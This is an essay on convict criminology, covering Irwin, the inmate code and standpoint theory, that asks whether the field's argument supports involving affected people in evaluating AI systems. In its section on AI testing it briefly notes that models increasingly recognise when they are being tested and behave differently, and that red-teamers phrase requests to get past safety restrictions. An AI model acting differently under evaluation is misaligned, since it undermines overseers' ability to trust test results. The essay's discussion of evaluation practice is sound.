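# Convict criminology as a model for involving affected people in evaluating AI systems

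## Convict criminology, and how deployed AI systems are evaluated

Convict criminology is research on crime and prisons by academics who have been imprisoned and allied academics who have not. It took shape in the United States in the 1990s. Its members hold that research on prisons is worse when former prisoners take no part in it, because they know things from lived experience that outside researchers miss. Some researchers now argue, similarly, that the people an AI system affects should help evaluate it. The two literatures have developed largely separately. Whether the older argument supports the newer one depends on what the criminologists claimed, and on who currently tests AI systems and how.

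### From a prison cell to a conference panel

The idea behind convict criminology predates the name. In 1887 the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin published a study of prisons that drew on his own confinement in Russia and France. Earle, Darley and colleagues, in *Convict criminology without guarantees*, think it was probably the first to combine social science with personal experience of prison. The movement itself, however, looks back to John Irwin. In 1952, aged 23, Irwin robbed a petrol station in Los Angeles and received a five-year sentence. He began studying in prison through a university extension programme. After his release he enrolled in physics at the University of California, Los Angeles, where the criminologist Donald Cressey persuaded him to switch to sociology. There he found that the prevailing theories of prison life did not match his own memory of it, and he went on to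 revise them with Cressey. Irwin received a doctorate from Berkeley in 1968 and taught at San Francisco State University for 27 years, according to *In Memory*, an obituary by Barbara Owen, a criminologist he had taught.

Irwin had always wanted to assemble a group of ex-convict scholars, but for most of that time hardly any held university posts. That changed with mass imprisonment. From the 1970s, the American crackdown on drugs helped to increase the prison population, and some of the people imprisoned later took degrees and started to teach. According to Earle and colleagues, several of them talked with Irwin in the mid-1990s and complained that they had to teach an account of crime they did not believe. Stephen Richards, who had spent three years in federal prison for distributing marijuana, was meanwhile discussing the same problem with Jeffrey Ian Ross. Ross had worked for several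 years in a correctional institution, as he explained on the podcast Social Science Bites.

The group went public in 1997, at the American Society of Criminology's annual meeting in San Diego. Chuck Terry, who had served time in California and Oregon, organised a panel called "Convicts Critique Criminology: The Last Seminar". It was the first time a group of self-declared ex-prisoners had presented themselves to the discipline as academics. Over dinner that evening, Irwin, Terry, Richards and the criminologist Jim Austin discussed what might come of it. Four years later, Richards and Ross (2001) published a manifesto, *Introducing the New School of Convict Criminology*, in the journal *Social Justice*. In 2003 they edited the first book, *Convict Criminology*.

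British criminologists held their first panel on convict criminology in 2011 and have put much of their effort into teaching. Bill Davies, a former prisoner who lectures at Leeds Beckett University, set up a course in which undergraduates and prisoners study together in a high-security prison for the same credits. The University of Padua hosted an international conference in 2019. Earle and colleagues also see early signs of convict criminology in Argentina and Brazil, but little sign of it in Africa, Asia or the Caribbean. Such work has had less recognition in Australia, where *Move over and make space for lived experience criminology* (Antojado and McPhee, 2025) proposes replacing the American label with a broader one.

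The American Society of Criminology gave convict criminology its own division in 2020, though the founders had originally meant to avoid becoming one, according to Ross in *Thinking Critically About the Next Decade of Convict Criminology*. The field is small; Ross put the division's registered membership at 80. Critics have called the field mostly white and male, although women now make up about half of the division. Tietjen, Cox and Trombley explain in *Marking 25 Years of Convict Criminology by Building a New Table* that the founders used "convict" to reclaim a term of abuse; some newer members would rather drop it from the name.

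### Prison and a doctorate

In the version of the manifesto reprinted in the *Journal of Prisoners on Prisons*, Richards and Ross (2004) define convict criminology mainly by who writes it. It consists of essays and empirical research by convicts or ex-convicts who hold a doctorate or are working towards one, and by "enlightened academics" who criticise existing research, policy and practice. Having been in prison is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to be a convict criminologist.

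The founders of convict criminology, Richards and Ross, made a doctorate a condition because of how they read the existing literature. They thought that prisoners' memoirs were authentic and compelling but that the prisoners could seldom connect them to academic research, while academics who interviewed prisoners knew the research but wrote from a privileged distance. They found that the literature lacked work by people with both prison experience and academic training. They claimed that such people would see things that someone with only one of the two would not, which is a narrower claim than that prisoners know best.

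Rod Earle, a British member, makes an even more modest claim in the Open University's *What is Convict criminology?*: "We may not know best, but we know prison well." Earle spent three months in prison as a young man and worries about claiming too much for so short a stay. Some members are less cautious. Schreeche-Powell (2026), in *Making Good to Making Space*, credits the movement with the much stronger claim that lived experience of imprisonment is a necessary standpoint for understanding punishment.

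Members who never went to prison helped found the group. They also extend its influence among other criminologists and help ex-prisoners finish their degrees and get university posts. Some of the ex-prisoners keep their past to themselves. Richards and Ross describe professors who feared for their research grants and graduate students who had yet to face the job market, so a list of names doesn't show who has been in prison. Membership has also broadened. By the fifteenth anniversary, the group's definition, as University of Ottawa Press quotes it, had added "practitioners" to the enlightened academics. Ross (2024) also welcomes people who have been arrested but not convicted and people with a loved one in prison.

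### The complaint about "managerial research"

The founders of convict criminology wanted to displace what they called "managerial research." They argue that government money dominates the study of prisons, that many of the academics and consultants who do the research are former police, prison, probation or parole officers with little empathy for prisoners, and that the results routinely disregard the harm that arrest, conviction and imprisonment do to people. Richards and Ross also object to analysts who work through data sets in an office and never talk to a prisoner, and they criticize reformers for rarely asking convicts what reforms they wanted.

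Ross has since offered an explanation of how the same outlook persists in teaching. Most students who take a course on prisons work in criminal justice or hope to, so textbooks describe how prisons run and what the staff do from management's point of view, and few take a critical approach.

The evidence for these claims is thin. Richards and Ross cite critics who agree with them, but they do not measure how much research each funder supports or compare former officers' findings with those of other researchers. A background on the staff side cannot be the whole problem either, since Ross himself started there. Their objection to how the research is arranged is stronger. If the authorities that run an institution pay for research on it, and people from its own ranks carry it out, the research will tend to answer the managers' questions, even if every researcher is honest. This concern also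 applies outside prisons, for example to AI companies, which run many of the tests on their own products.

### Who tests AI systems, and how

A deployed AI system is an AI model in use on or by real people, together with its interface, settings and the organisation around it. The developer builds the system, and the deployer puts it to use. The deployer may be a different organisation, such as a hospital or county government that buys the system from a software company.

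The most familiar tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a standard way so that models can be compared. The tasks might be multiple-choice questions, programming problems or office work in a simulated workplace. Companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks when making release decisions. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped produce, it is often difficult to judge the validity of these tests, meaning how well they measure what they are meant to measure. Once many models score near the top, a benchmark hardly distinguishes between them. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. And a fixed set of tasks will miss problems that arise in uses nobody foresaw.

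Adversarial testing, usually called red-teaming, is more flexible because testers can adapt to the particular system. They act as attackers and look for ways to make the system misbehave, for example by phrasing requests to get past its safety restrictions. But a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the system has none, especially if the team had little time or access. Bengio and colleagues note that the results depend on who is on the team and what instructions they receive. Convict criminologists make a fairly similar point about research on prisons, and Bengio and colleagues have no stake in that dispute.

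An audit is a systematic examination against stated standards. Auditors may look at a model's performance and effects, or at whether the company follows the law and its own procedures. They may be company staff or outsiders, and are normally experts of some kind.

Evaluation also includes monitoring after release, which means watching for failures and misuse once the public has the system. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update published between the two annual editions, presents monitoring as one of several layers, so that a failure in training or at deployment can still be caught. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well any of these practices work in the real world, partly because so few incidents get reported.

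Developers do much of this evaluation themselves, and some report little of it. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from outsiders. They scored each from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enough detail for a reader to understand the result) on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64.

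That gap needs careful interpretation, because the team found the outside papers by searching for evaluations of each topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones, whereas a developer scored zero for any topic it skipped. The scores also measure how fully someone reported a test, not how good the test was. Even so, the developers' average is below the score for a vague mention. Reuel and colleagues assessed only models, not systems in use, because they reasoned that testing those systems takes knowledge of the setting, which developers often lack.

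One might expect affected people to have that knowledge. Involving them in choosing what to measure, gathering evidence or interpreting results is usually called participatory evaluation. It mostly takes the form of workshops, user studies and deliberations, which can reveal harms that standard metrics miss, as *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) notes. Official guidance is favourable to the idea. Bengio and colleagues say that people in the field often consider an evaluation more likely to identify risks if it includes impacted communities, though this is an opinion, not a measured effect. Practice lags behind the guidance. *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026), which asked young people to check AI-based measures of how students talk in class, describes their perspectives as especially rare after researchers have built a measure.

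### Users, decision subjects and third parties

"Affected people" covers everyone whose life a system touches, and they stand in very different relations to it.

A teacher who plans lessons with a chatbot is a user. She can see what the system produces, reword her prompt and notice when the output misrepresents her community.

A decision subject is someone about whom a system makes or informs a decision, and who often never uses the system. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored families for risk when a caller to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, alleges maltreatment. The score goes to the county's staff. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of the county's official documents, lists the outside stakeholders named in the county's evaluation of the process. The list includes caseworkers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family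 court judge, but not the families.

Third parties neither use the system nor face a decision from it. One example is a woman whose face somebody puts into a sexual image with an AI image generator. She may have had no dealings with the company and may learn about the image only when someone shows it to her.

Given these differences, whether the criminologists' argument transfers to AI depends on whether living with the consequences of an AI system teaches people something that evaluators need and cannot learn another way. Irwin could test the sociologists' theories against his memory because he had spent years in prison. A parent in Allegheny County may remember an investigator's visit but know nothing about the score that came before it. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawai'i, found that auditing AI for harms requires situated knowledge that outsiders may lack.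 That is encouraging, but teachers who can question a system themselves are an easier case than a parent who may not know about the score.

AI developers have more control over access than prison authorities do. Prison authorities decide which researchers come in, but they cannot take away what a prisoner knows on release. Reuel and colleagues found that only developers can report with authority on where the training data came from or who did the labelling, and Bengio and colleagues list limited access among the difficulties that external red teams face. If a developer invites affected people to examine its system, but also picks the people and decides what they may see, this might correct the fault Richards and Ross complained of, or it might be managerial research carried out by different people.

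## What first-hand experience of prison is said to reveal

The founders' criticism of managerial research explains why existing work on prisons might be poor, but not what former prisoners would add. Convict criminologists have given answers that range from modest to extravagant. Evidence for a modest answer is no reason to accept an extravagant one, so it helps to distinguish them.

### Three strengths of the claim

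The weak claim is that research on prisons omits something useful when former prisoners take no part in it. Newbold and Ross, in *Convict Criminology at the Crossroads* (2013), present this as the group's original position, which was that policymakers and practitioners should take account of the research-based opinions of people who have served time. Greg Newbold himself served a seven-and-a-half-year term for selling heroin before he became a sociologist in New Zealand. A single useful finding that nobody else had produced would establish the weak claim, which implies nothing about the quality of everyone else's work.

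The middle claim is that former prisoners notice errors that outsiders miss. Irwin made it in 2003, when he traced some criminologists' false conclusions to a basic misunderstanding of what they saw and heard. Newbold, Ross and colleagues (2014), in *Prison Research from the Inside*, describe how such misunderstandings might arise. Researchers fix survey questions before anyone has answered them, and a researcher who does not know prisoners' idiom can misread the replies. Prisoners may also tailor their answers if they fear for their chances of release. Evidence for this claim has to include actual mistakes that outsiders made about prison and that a former prisoner's experience helped to correct.

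The strong claim is that only people who have been imprisoned can know prison properly. According to Newbold and Ross, who reject that claim, some of the founders came close to making it on conference panels. These founders suggested that prison gives people a unique insight, which deepens the longer they stay and the worse the conditions are. A few implied that writing on prison by anyone who had never been locked up was suspect. These are two critics' recollections, so the founders may have put it more carefully. In the manifesto, however, Richards and Ross urge other criminologists to go into prisons, spend time with convicts and listen to them, which would be pointless if outsiders could not learn about prison that way.

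### Kropotkin and the distinguished visitor

The classic statement of the strong claim is Kropotkin's: "To know the reality, one must oneself have been a prisoner." Earle and colleagues call this the basic premise of convict criminology. In context, though, it is a remark about testimony. In his book *In Russian and French Prisons*, Kropotkin imagines a "distinguished visitor" touring one of Russia's central prisons, where convicts served the first part of a hard-labour sentence. The visitor sees a dirty building full of idle men. If he questions them, they tell him they are quite satisfied.

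Kropotkin then explains why prisoners would lie. One former inmate recalled an inspector asking about the food. The prisoners praised it, and even listed dishes they had never smelt. If they had complained, the inspector would have lectured the governor and left, and those who complained would have been flogged or put in the punishment cell.

This is a good argument, but it proves less than the famous sentence. It shows that a visitor cannot rely on what frightened people tell him while their jailer is in charge, but outsiders have other ways to find out, and Kropotkin himself used several. He took the story of the inspector from another man's published account. He also compared official publications. One put deaths among prisoners in three provinces at 431 in 1883, while a medical report from the same ministry listed 1,017 that year in those provinces' prison hospitals alone. Anyone with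 access to both volumes could have noticed the discrepancy. Russian officials also knew how bad things were. Kropotkin remarks that they admitted it among Russian friends and did not hide it in reports to their ministries.

Kropotkin's own confinement helped him most in understanding the House of Detention in St Petersburg, a model prison that the authorities liked to show to foreigners. During his three months there, he learned how it was kept so clean. The prisoners spent all morning sweeping and polishing the asphalt floors, and then breathed the dust. When he made a paper shade for his gas lamp, enough dust settled on it within a few hours for him to draw patterns with his finger. A visitor who admired the floor would probably not have asked how it was kept clean. But an official committee also investigated the building's bad air, and concluded in 1881 that only a complete rebuilding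 would cure it. Living there taught Kropotkin something that a tour would not have, but investigators with enough time and authority could reach much the same conclusion.

### Four kinds of knowledge

"Knowing prison" can mean at least four things, and the case for experience is not equally good for all of them.

Former prisoners are said to know, among other things, what imprisonment feels like. Kropotkin spent two and a half years in solitary confinement, where prisoners talked by knocking on the walls. He writes that the knocking was a great relief until a neighbour began to lose his mind and each message brought more of the man's hallucinations. An outside researcher could record that prisoners knock on walls and still have no idea what it was like for them. The strong claim is most plausible here, although Kropotkin's readers do learn something from his description. Such knowledge can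 also have practical uses. Earle and colleagues describe a project to design a talking therapy for suicidal prisoners. The project recruited David Honeywell, a criminologist who had been suicidal in prison himself. He knew what it was like to be left there without help, and he had the training to work on the research design.

Another is knowing how the institution works in practice, such as which rules the officers enforce, what a job in the kitchen is worth and whom to ask for a favour. Prisoners learn this because their comfort and safety depend on it, but officers learn much of it too. When Newbold wrote a history of the New Zealand prison where he had been held, he relied on interviews with retired officers as well as criminals. Newbold and colleagues say that the officers would normally have been suspicious of an outsider but talked to him because of his prison connections. In that case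 his past was valuable because it gave him access to what other people knew, which is different from already knowing it himself.

First-hand experience may also reveal what a prison conceals from outsiders. Current prisoners are poorly placed to report it because, as Richards and Ross describe, prison authorities read their mail, record their calls and confiscate manuscripts. An ex-prisoner with a university post is much harder to silence. But a prison can also hide things from its prisoners. A clerk or an auditor may be a better witness to deaths across three provinces, which a prisoner cannot count from his cell, or to the theft of his food allowance, which is recorded in accounts he cannot inspect.

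Finally, first-hand experience is said to reveal which questions matter. Surveys of prisoners tend to concentrate on whatever concerns the administration, according to work that Newbold and colleagues cite. Richards and Ross's list of reforms includes shorter sentences, but also single cells, better food and an end to the use of prison informers, which a manager might not think to study. Earle and colleagues report that Booth and Harriot, two women who had been in prison, complain that academics extract their knowledge and reduce it to anonymous quotations. The two women argue that working with former prisoners as partners would produce better questions. That seems likely, but it would not settle how to rank those questions against the ones that officers or victims of crime would ask.

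It is often hard to tell how much a researcher's past contributed to a result. In 1995 New Zealand's Department of Corrections wanted to know why prisoners escape, and its contractor hired Newbold to interview every inmate with a record of escaping. The final report found that pressures inside and outside the prison drove more escapes than a simple desire for freedom. The men may well have been franker with Newbold, but no interviewer without a prison record asked them the same questions, so nobody can say what difference Newbold's record made.

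### Irwin, Cressey and the inmate code

Irwin's early work is the best evidence for the middle claim, because the mistaken theory, the objection to it and the later tests are all documented.

In the 1950s sociologists were trying to explain the inmate code, a set of unwritten rules that they kept finding in American prisons. Prisoners were expected not to inform on or exploit one another, to stay calm and to show no weakness. Gresham Sykes, in *The Society of Captives* (1958), a study of a maximum-security prison in New Jersey, traced inmate culture to the loss of liberty, goods and services, heterosexual relationships, autonomy and security. Prisoners cannot recover these things, but following the code helps them stick together, which can make the loss easier to bear. This explanation became known as the deprivation model. It implies that similar prisons should produce similar codes, more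 or less regardless of who is in them.

This kind of theory had clashed with Irwin's memory. He and Cressey discussed the mismatch at length and then interviewed many ex-convicts. Their article, *Thieves, Convicts and the Inmate Culture*, came out in 1962, and later in Spanish as *Ladrones, presos y la cultura carcelaria* (Irwin and Cressey, 2014).

Irwin and Cressey did not doubt that inmate society as a whole is a response to the problems of imprisonment, but they disputed where the prisoners' solutions come from. They pointed out that the rules of the inmate code are also the rules of professional thieves outside. A thief needs partners who will not inform on him and who stay calm under pressure. He also expects to go to prison now and then, so other thieves teach him how to serve a sentence with as little trouble as possible. Such a man must therefore have learned the code before he arrived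 in prison.

Irwin and Cressey then argued that "inmate culture" was a mixture, and divided prisoners roughly into three groups. Men oriented to the thief subculture care about their reputation among criminals in general and mainly want to get out. Men oriented to the "convict" subculture, many of whom grew up in juvenile institutions, seek status inside the prison through influence, information and trade. A large third group rejects both subcultures and tries to live by conventional standards.

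The division between thieves and convicts explains behaviour that looks the same from outside. Both steal food, but the thief takes some when he gets the chance and eats it or shares it with friends, while the convict runs a regular supply and sells it. In one prison, two convicts who worked in the dentist's office charged other inmates cigarettes for an appointment. After a well-known thief got a job there, a man whom a friend could vouch for as "right" or "solid" would see the dentist the next day, free of charge. An observer who noted only that inmates controlled the appointments would have missed this change.

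The article argues largely from vivid examples of individual men and from other people's published findings, and does not measure how common each type was. Its explanation, which became known as the importation model, needed testing on larger samples.

### How the two models fared

Most of the tests used questionnaires and prison records. Researchers measured how far each prisoner had accepted the norms of inmate society, a process called prisonization, or counted how often he broke the rules. Then they checked which factors predicted the result. They used security level, sentence length and feelings of powerlessness as measures of deprivation, and age, criminal history and other facts from before the sentence as measures of importation.

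Thomas and Foster (1972), in *Prisonization in the Inmate Contraculture*, surveyed 276 men in a maximum-security penitentiary. Influences from outside the prison partly explained how the men adapted to it, as Irwin and Cressey would have predicted, but did not explain it fully. Findings from 98 women in two Canadian institutions did not fully support either model, though importation explained somewhat better who adopted the inmate code.

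A single prison is a poor place to test the effect of deprivation, because everyone there lives under roughly the same regime. Gruninger (1975), in *Criminal Maturity, Prison Roles and Normative Alienation*, therefore compared 25 prisons in the United States, Mexico, Spain, Germany and Great Britain. He pointed out that a problem with all such comparisons is that the authorities may send more sophisticated offenders to harsher prisons. If prisoners in harsh prisons hold more strongly to the inmate code, the cause could be the prison or the kind of men sent there.

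*The Code of the Street and Inmate Violence* is closer to what Irwin and Cressey had in mind, because it measures beliefs instead of inferring them from a man's age or record. The "code of the street" is a set of beliefs about respect and violence in poor city neighbourhoods. The hypothesis was that people who held these beliefs more strongly would be more violent once in prison, and that disciplinary sanctions, gang involvement and a lack of family support would amplify the effect. The results favoured importation, but they hardly count against Sykes, because the second half of the hypothesis also gives prison conditions a role.

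A more direct challenge to the deprivation model comes from a researcher's comparison of 179 inmates of high-security federal penitentiaries with 190 inmates of low-security camps, which he summarises on the trade site Corrections1. If deprivation causes misconduct, the penitentiaries should have had more of it, but the rates did not differ significantly. This result is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the importation model, because prisoners with worse records usually go to the more secure prisons and should have misbehaved more there.

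Overall, the evidence suggests that what people bring into prison matters and that prison conditions may matter too. Irwin was right that the prevailing theories were missing something. The deprivation model remained part of the explanation, roughly as he and Cressey had conceded at the start.

### What Irwin's memory contributed

Irwin's experience was very useful because it let him see that an accepted theory was wrong, or at least incomplete, before he had any data. It probably also helped with the interviews, since he knew the language and the people. But he could not know from memory alone how far his experience applied to other prisons. Sykes had done his research in New Jersey and Irwin had served his time in California, so each might have been right about a different place, and interviews and surveys were needed to find out.

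The idea of importation was not altogether new either. Irwin and Cressey describe it as the traditional view, from which Sykes and others had departed. Donald Clemmer, a sociologist on the staff of an Illinois prison, had observed before the war that a prisoner's conformity depends partly on his life before prison. This counts against the strong claim, because it shows that someone without a criminal record could have the idea.

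This history supports the middle claim much better. Clarence Schrag, another sociologist, had collected data on prisoners' lives both before and during their sentences. He found that the men most loyal to the code had often grown up among people who lived by illegitimate norms. Yet he kept describing the inmates' social system as originating inside the prison. Cressey had contradicted himself in the same way in his earlier work, as he acknowledged in the 1962 article. So capable outsiders had the relevant evidence but did not draw the conclusion until one of them argued with a man who remembered prison differently.

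Frank Tannenbaum may be a second case. He spent a year in prison in New York for unlawful assembly, including two months in solitary confinement, and later became a professor at Columbia. In *Crime and the Community* (1938) he argued that officials help to make a boy a criminal when they single him out and describe him as one, an idea that anticipated labelling theory. Newbold and colleagues say that his reflections on his imprisonment partly inspired this argument. But Earle and colleagues also credit his work with boys on the street, and nobody can now separate the two influences.

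Irwin's example shows that first-hand experience can expose an error in a respected theory, but two successes are not enough to show how often it does. Criminologists remember Irwin because his objection held up. They have no record of the former prisoners who wrongly rejected a theory because it clashed with their memory.

### Standpoint theory

Standpoint theory gives a general reason to expect more such cases. It is the view that social position shapes what people can know, and that some disadvantaged positions can give people an advantage in understanding. The idea goes back to Hegel's discussion of master and servant and to the Marxist argument that workers can understand capitalism better than owners can. Feminist philosophers developed it from the 1970s on.

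Sandra Harding argues in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1992) that researchers using ordinary scientific methods are fairly good at catching one another's mistakes when their assumptions differ, but much worse at catching an assumption the whole field shares. Whoever repeats the study shares that assumption too. She proposes starting research from the lives of people the field has left out, because questions that arise there are more likely to expose such assumptions. She also wants researchers to examine their own position as critically as they examine their evidence, a standard she calls "strong objectivity".

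Harding wants more objectivity in research, and thinks that starting from marginalised lives is a way to get it. The history of the inmate code fits this view fairly well. Sociologists who studied prisons as self-contained societies looked for the code's causes inside the walls. Irwin had less reason to, because he had known thieves before he knew sociologists. Richards and Ross's manifesto fits less well, because they call objectivity an illusion and want researchers to take the prisoners' side.

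Alison Wylie, in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), rejects two assumptions that critics often attribute to standpoint theory: that all members of a social group share some essential nature, and that disadvantaged people automatically know better. Her main example is Blanche, a black domestic worker in Barbara Neely's detective novels. Blanche has to study her white employers closely because her livelihood depends on their moods, while they scarcely notice her. She therefore sees evidence they would hide from guests, and has little reason to believe the flattering story they tell about themselves. Wylie treats this as an advantage on particular questions. It could help Blanche solve a murder in the house, but she could still be badly placed to judge the family's investments.

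Standpoint theorists also distinguish a standpoint from a social location. A person has a location simply by being where they are, but achieves a standpoint by reflecting critically on how that location, and the power relations around it, affect what they and others can see. Many of these theorists think people do this collectively, by comparing experiences, often during a political struggle. Irwin's five years in prison gave him a location, but his disagreement with the sociologists took shape only later, when he had read their theories and had someone to argue with. Earle and colleagues describe something similar in Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher who served five years for bank robbery and thought that some experiences make sense only after the event. They warn their fellow convict criminologists against assuming that a person's social position determines what they know.

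The founders' insistence on a doctorate only loosely matches this requirement. Graduate training could help someone reflect on prison, but it could also teach them the assumptions they were in a position to question. A group of prisoners who compare their experiences and work out how their prison runs might achieve a standpoint even if none of them has a degree.

Standpoint theory best supports the middle of the three claims. It explains why former prisoners might catch errors that others miss, and predicts that this will happen mostly where researchers share assumptions that suit the people in charge. The weak claim follows easily from this. The theory does not support the strong claim, since Wylie holds that position guarantees nothing, and Harding holds that researchers can learn to start from lives unlike their own. If Harding is right, members of convict criminology who never went to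 prison can not only lend their colleagues respectability but also take a question that came from one prisoner's experience and test whether the answer holds in other prisons.

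## Whether experience is the same as expertise

Newbold and Ross, two leading figures in convict criminology, have warned their colleagues against treating a prison sentence as a qualification. They argue that imprisonment is no substitute for careful, controlled research, and that if time in prison were enough to make someone an authority, every hospital patient would be an expert on the health care system. Newbold spent years in prison and Ross helped to found the school, so their warning is hard to attribute to academic snobbery.

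### The hospital patient

Comparing prisoners to hospital patients works well against the strong claim that only prisoners can know prison. A patient who has spent a month on a ward does not know what her treatment cost, or how people with the same illness fared on a different drug. Newbold and Ross think a prisoner is in a similar position, because prisons and prisoners vary widely. Prison may give someone what the sociologist Max Weber called *Verstehen*, an understanding of how people see their own situation, but it does not give them a comparison group.

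But patient involvement has become increasingly normal in research on health services, according to Earle and colleagues, and some funders insist on it. Health researchers still run controlled trials. A trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure, while the patients who took it may point out that it left them too tired to work, which nobody had thought to measure. So the comparison is a good reason not to let experience settle a question by itself, but it gives little reason to keep people with that experience out of the research.

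### Grievances, anecdotes and activism

Critics outside the school have been harsher. According to Newbold and Ross, these critics accuse convict criminologists of lacking objectivity, overgeneralising about scholars who have never been in prison, and parading their criminal records as though these gave them superior insight. They also object to grandiose claims about members' achievements and to members who blame failed careers on prejudice. In private, some have called convict criminologists dilettantes.

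Newbold and Ross concede much of this. Early conference panels tended to turn into war stories, and members airing personal grievances put off some potential recruits. Newbold and colleagues recall that Irwin himself regularly scolded the group for relying on anecdote and neglecting empirical work.

The charge about objectivity is more serious than the charge of boasting. A boastful researcher may still be right, but one who feels wronged by a prison has a motive to think badly of it. Newbold and colleagues reply that outsiders have feelings too. They cite Yvonne Jewkes, an academic who came to feel empathy for Harry Roberts, a prisoner 33 years into a life sentence for murdering three policemen. They suggest she might have reacted differently had she known any of the policemen. They do not ask researchers to suppress emotion, which can deepen their understanding, but they do ask them to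 ground their observations in facts that other people can verify, which is sensible advice for any researcher. The Jewkes example shows that researchers without a criminal record are not necessarily neutral, but former prisoners could still be more partial than other researchers.

Newbold and Ross, who called themselves academics rather than activists, also thought the school had to choose between activism and science. They cited America's "three strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences on repeat offenders, as proof that a campaign can succeed through sensational examples and emotive argument while research and logic get less attention. Academic work is slower, but they expected its results to last longer.

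Ross has since taken a more relaxed view. Ross and Tietjen (2024), in *Every Picture Tells a Story*, count research and mentoring as forms of activism, alongside newspaper articles and street protests, and favour campaigning that rests on rigorous, refereed work. This broad definition removes much of the conflict between research and activism, because publishing a study of prisons already counts as both. The two still conflict when a study's findings undermine the campaign. They can also conflict over methods. Ross and Tietjen approvingly quote British members who want to resist pressure to produce "quantitative, hypothesis-testing (voodoo, positivistic) research". Yet without hypothesis-testing, nobody would know that Irwin and Cressey's account of the inmate code was partly right and partly wrong.

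### Experience as something to explain

All these critics accept that a prisoner's experience is good evidence, within limits. The historian Joan Scott (1991), in *The Evidence of Experience*, is less sure. She was writing about historians who document the lives of people left out of earlier histories. These historians treat those people's accounts as the foundation of their explanations, since nobody seems better placed to know what a person lived through than that person. But people make sense of what happens to them with categories they learned from others. Experience, she writes, is "at once always already an interpretation and something that needs to be interpreted".

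Her main example is a memoir by Samuel Delany, a black gay writer of science fiction. In 1963 Delany visited the St. Marks bathhouse in New York for the first time and saw a large room full of men having sex under dim blue bulbs. In the 1950s people commonly pictured homosexuals as isolated perverts. Delany now felt that he belonged to a population of millions, which gave him a sense of political power.

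Scott prefers a reading, suggested to her by the literary critic Karen Swann, in which Delany exchanged one interpretation for another, over the simpler reading that he saw a truth society had hidden. He had seen one room, in bad light, and imagined the millions of gay men. He was right that there were millions, but he could not have learned it by looking into that room. Delany also remarks that the words "black" and "gay" did not yet have their later meanings at the time, so he wrote the memoir with concepts he had lacked when he stood in the doorway.

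Scott worries that historians who stop at testimony can establish that a group suffers repression without explaining how the repression works or how people came to see themselves as part of that group. The name "convict criminologist" raises the same problem, because many critical criminologists hold that "criminal" is a category that societies construct rather than a natural kind of person. Earle and colleagues admit that it is paradoxical to hold this view while calling oneself a convict.

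Earle and colleagues come to Scott's argument through Voronka, a writer on mental health who has worked as a lived-experience expert herself. She says she learned by trial and error the benefits and drawbacks of using that status to authorise her knowledge. They then turn to the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who had clashed with E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, over how far arguments could rely on experience. Scott also criticises Thompson, for letting readers forget that he had decided which of the workers' experiences mattered.

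Hall feared that appeals to experience could become circular, with the account treated as true because the speaker lived it and the speaker given authority because the account is true. He gave the example of the Narodniks, Russian revolutionaries who believed that peasants were naturally progressive because they lived close to the land. Most peasants supported the tsar, so amplifying their voice would have meant amplifying support for the monarchy. Earle and colleagues conclude from Hall that experience opens up many possibilities but guarantees nothing. They think giving prisoners a platform is worthwhile, but that convict criminologists must also work out why prisoners think what they think.

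Hall's warning applies to testimony that favours the authorities as well as testimony against them. A prisoner may believe he deserved a beating, and a researcher who defers to him will record that the officers behaved properly.

*In Defense of Experience* (2020) objects to Scott's redefinition of experience as a linguistic event and finds its consequences problematic both philosophically and politically. One difficulty with her view is that a man in solitary confinement may suffer in ways he has no words for. Scott does allow that experience can upset what people take for granted when the meanings available to them conflict, which is roughly what happened to Irwin when he read the sociologists. Her argument is a reason to question testimony, including one's own, but she does not propose discarding testimony.

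### The case for expertise by experience

Antojado, Bloggs and Doyle (2025), in *Lived experience to lived experience expertise*, defend a more ambitious view. One of them studied criminology in an Australian prison between 2019 and 2021 and wrote an essay in favour of using lived experience in the discipline. The marker commented that having been in prison did not automatically make someone an expert on it. The article began partly as an attempt to prove the marker wrong.

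It relies on a distinction from Sandhu, a writer on leadership. Lived experience is direct personal experience of a social issue, and lived experience expertise is the insight someone gains from it. Accepting this distinction means conceding the marker's point, since a person can have the experience without gaining much insight. But it leaves open where people gain that insight, and a university is only one possibility.

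Antojado and colleagues want academics to treat this knowledge as complementary to their own, not supplementary. Earle and colleagues, by contrast, say that experience "conditions and supplements" theory and conventional research. The difference matters when former prisoners' accounts contradict a survey's findings. The findings presumably take precedence if the prisoners' knowledge is a supplement, but if it is a complement, someone has to find out why the two differ.

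One objection is that a personal account describes only one person's experience. Antojado (2023), in *Nothing About Us Without Us*, answers this with a two-stage scheme. First, themes recur within one prisoner's experience, such as feeling subjugated by the uniform or detached after a visit. Second, when many prisoners pool their accounts, the themes they share form what he calls a "common experiential narrative". He does not think this narrative applies everywhere, so he thinks accounts from Australian prisons should inform Australian courses and women's accounts should inform research on women.

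Pooling people's accounts helps remove what is peculiar to one person, but it cannot remove a mistake everyone shares, as the Narodniks' peasants show. It may also discard the rare experience that matters most, such as an assault in a part of the prison few inmates ever see. Antojado and colleagues regard advocacy as built into lived-experience work, which makes it more important to have a way to find out when an expert by experience is wrong. Other researchers could check Irwin's claims, for example, by surveying prisoners.

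### Experience and training in one person

The founders' solution was to combine experience and research training in the same person. Work that Richards and Richard Jones, both academics who had served time in prison, did for the state of Kentucky shows the advantage. In the early 2000s the authorities wanted to know why so many people on parole failed and went back to prison. Richards and Jones interviewed current and former parolees, including those who had succeeded, whereas a prisoner relying on memory would mostly have known the men who came back. Newbold and colleagues report that the two described a "perpetual incarceration machine" that recycled people between prison and parole without adequate support, resources or coping skills.

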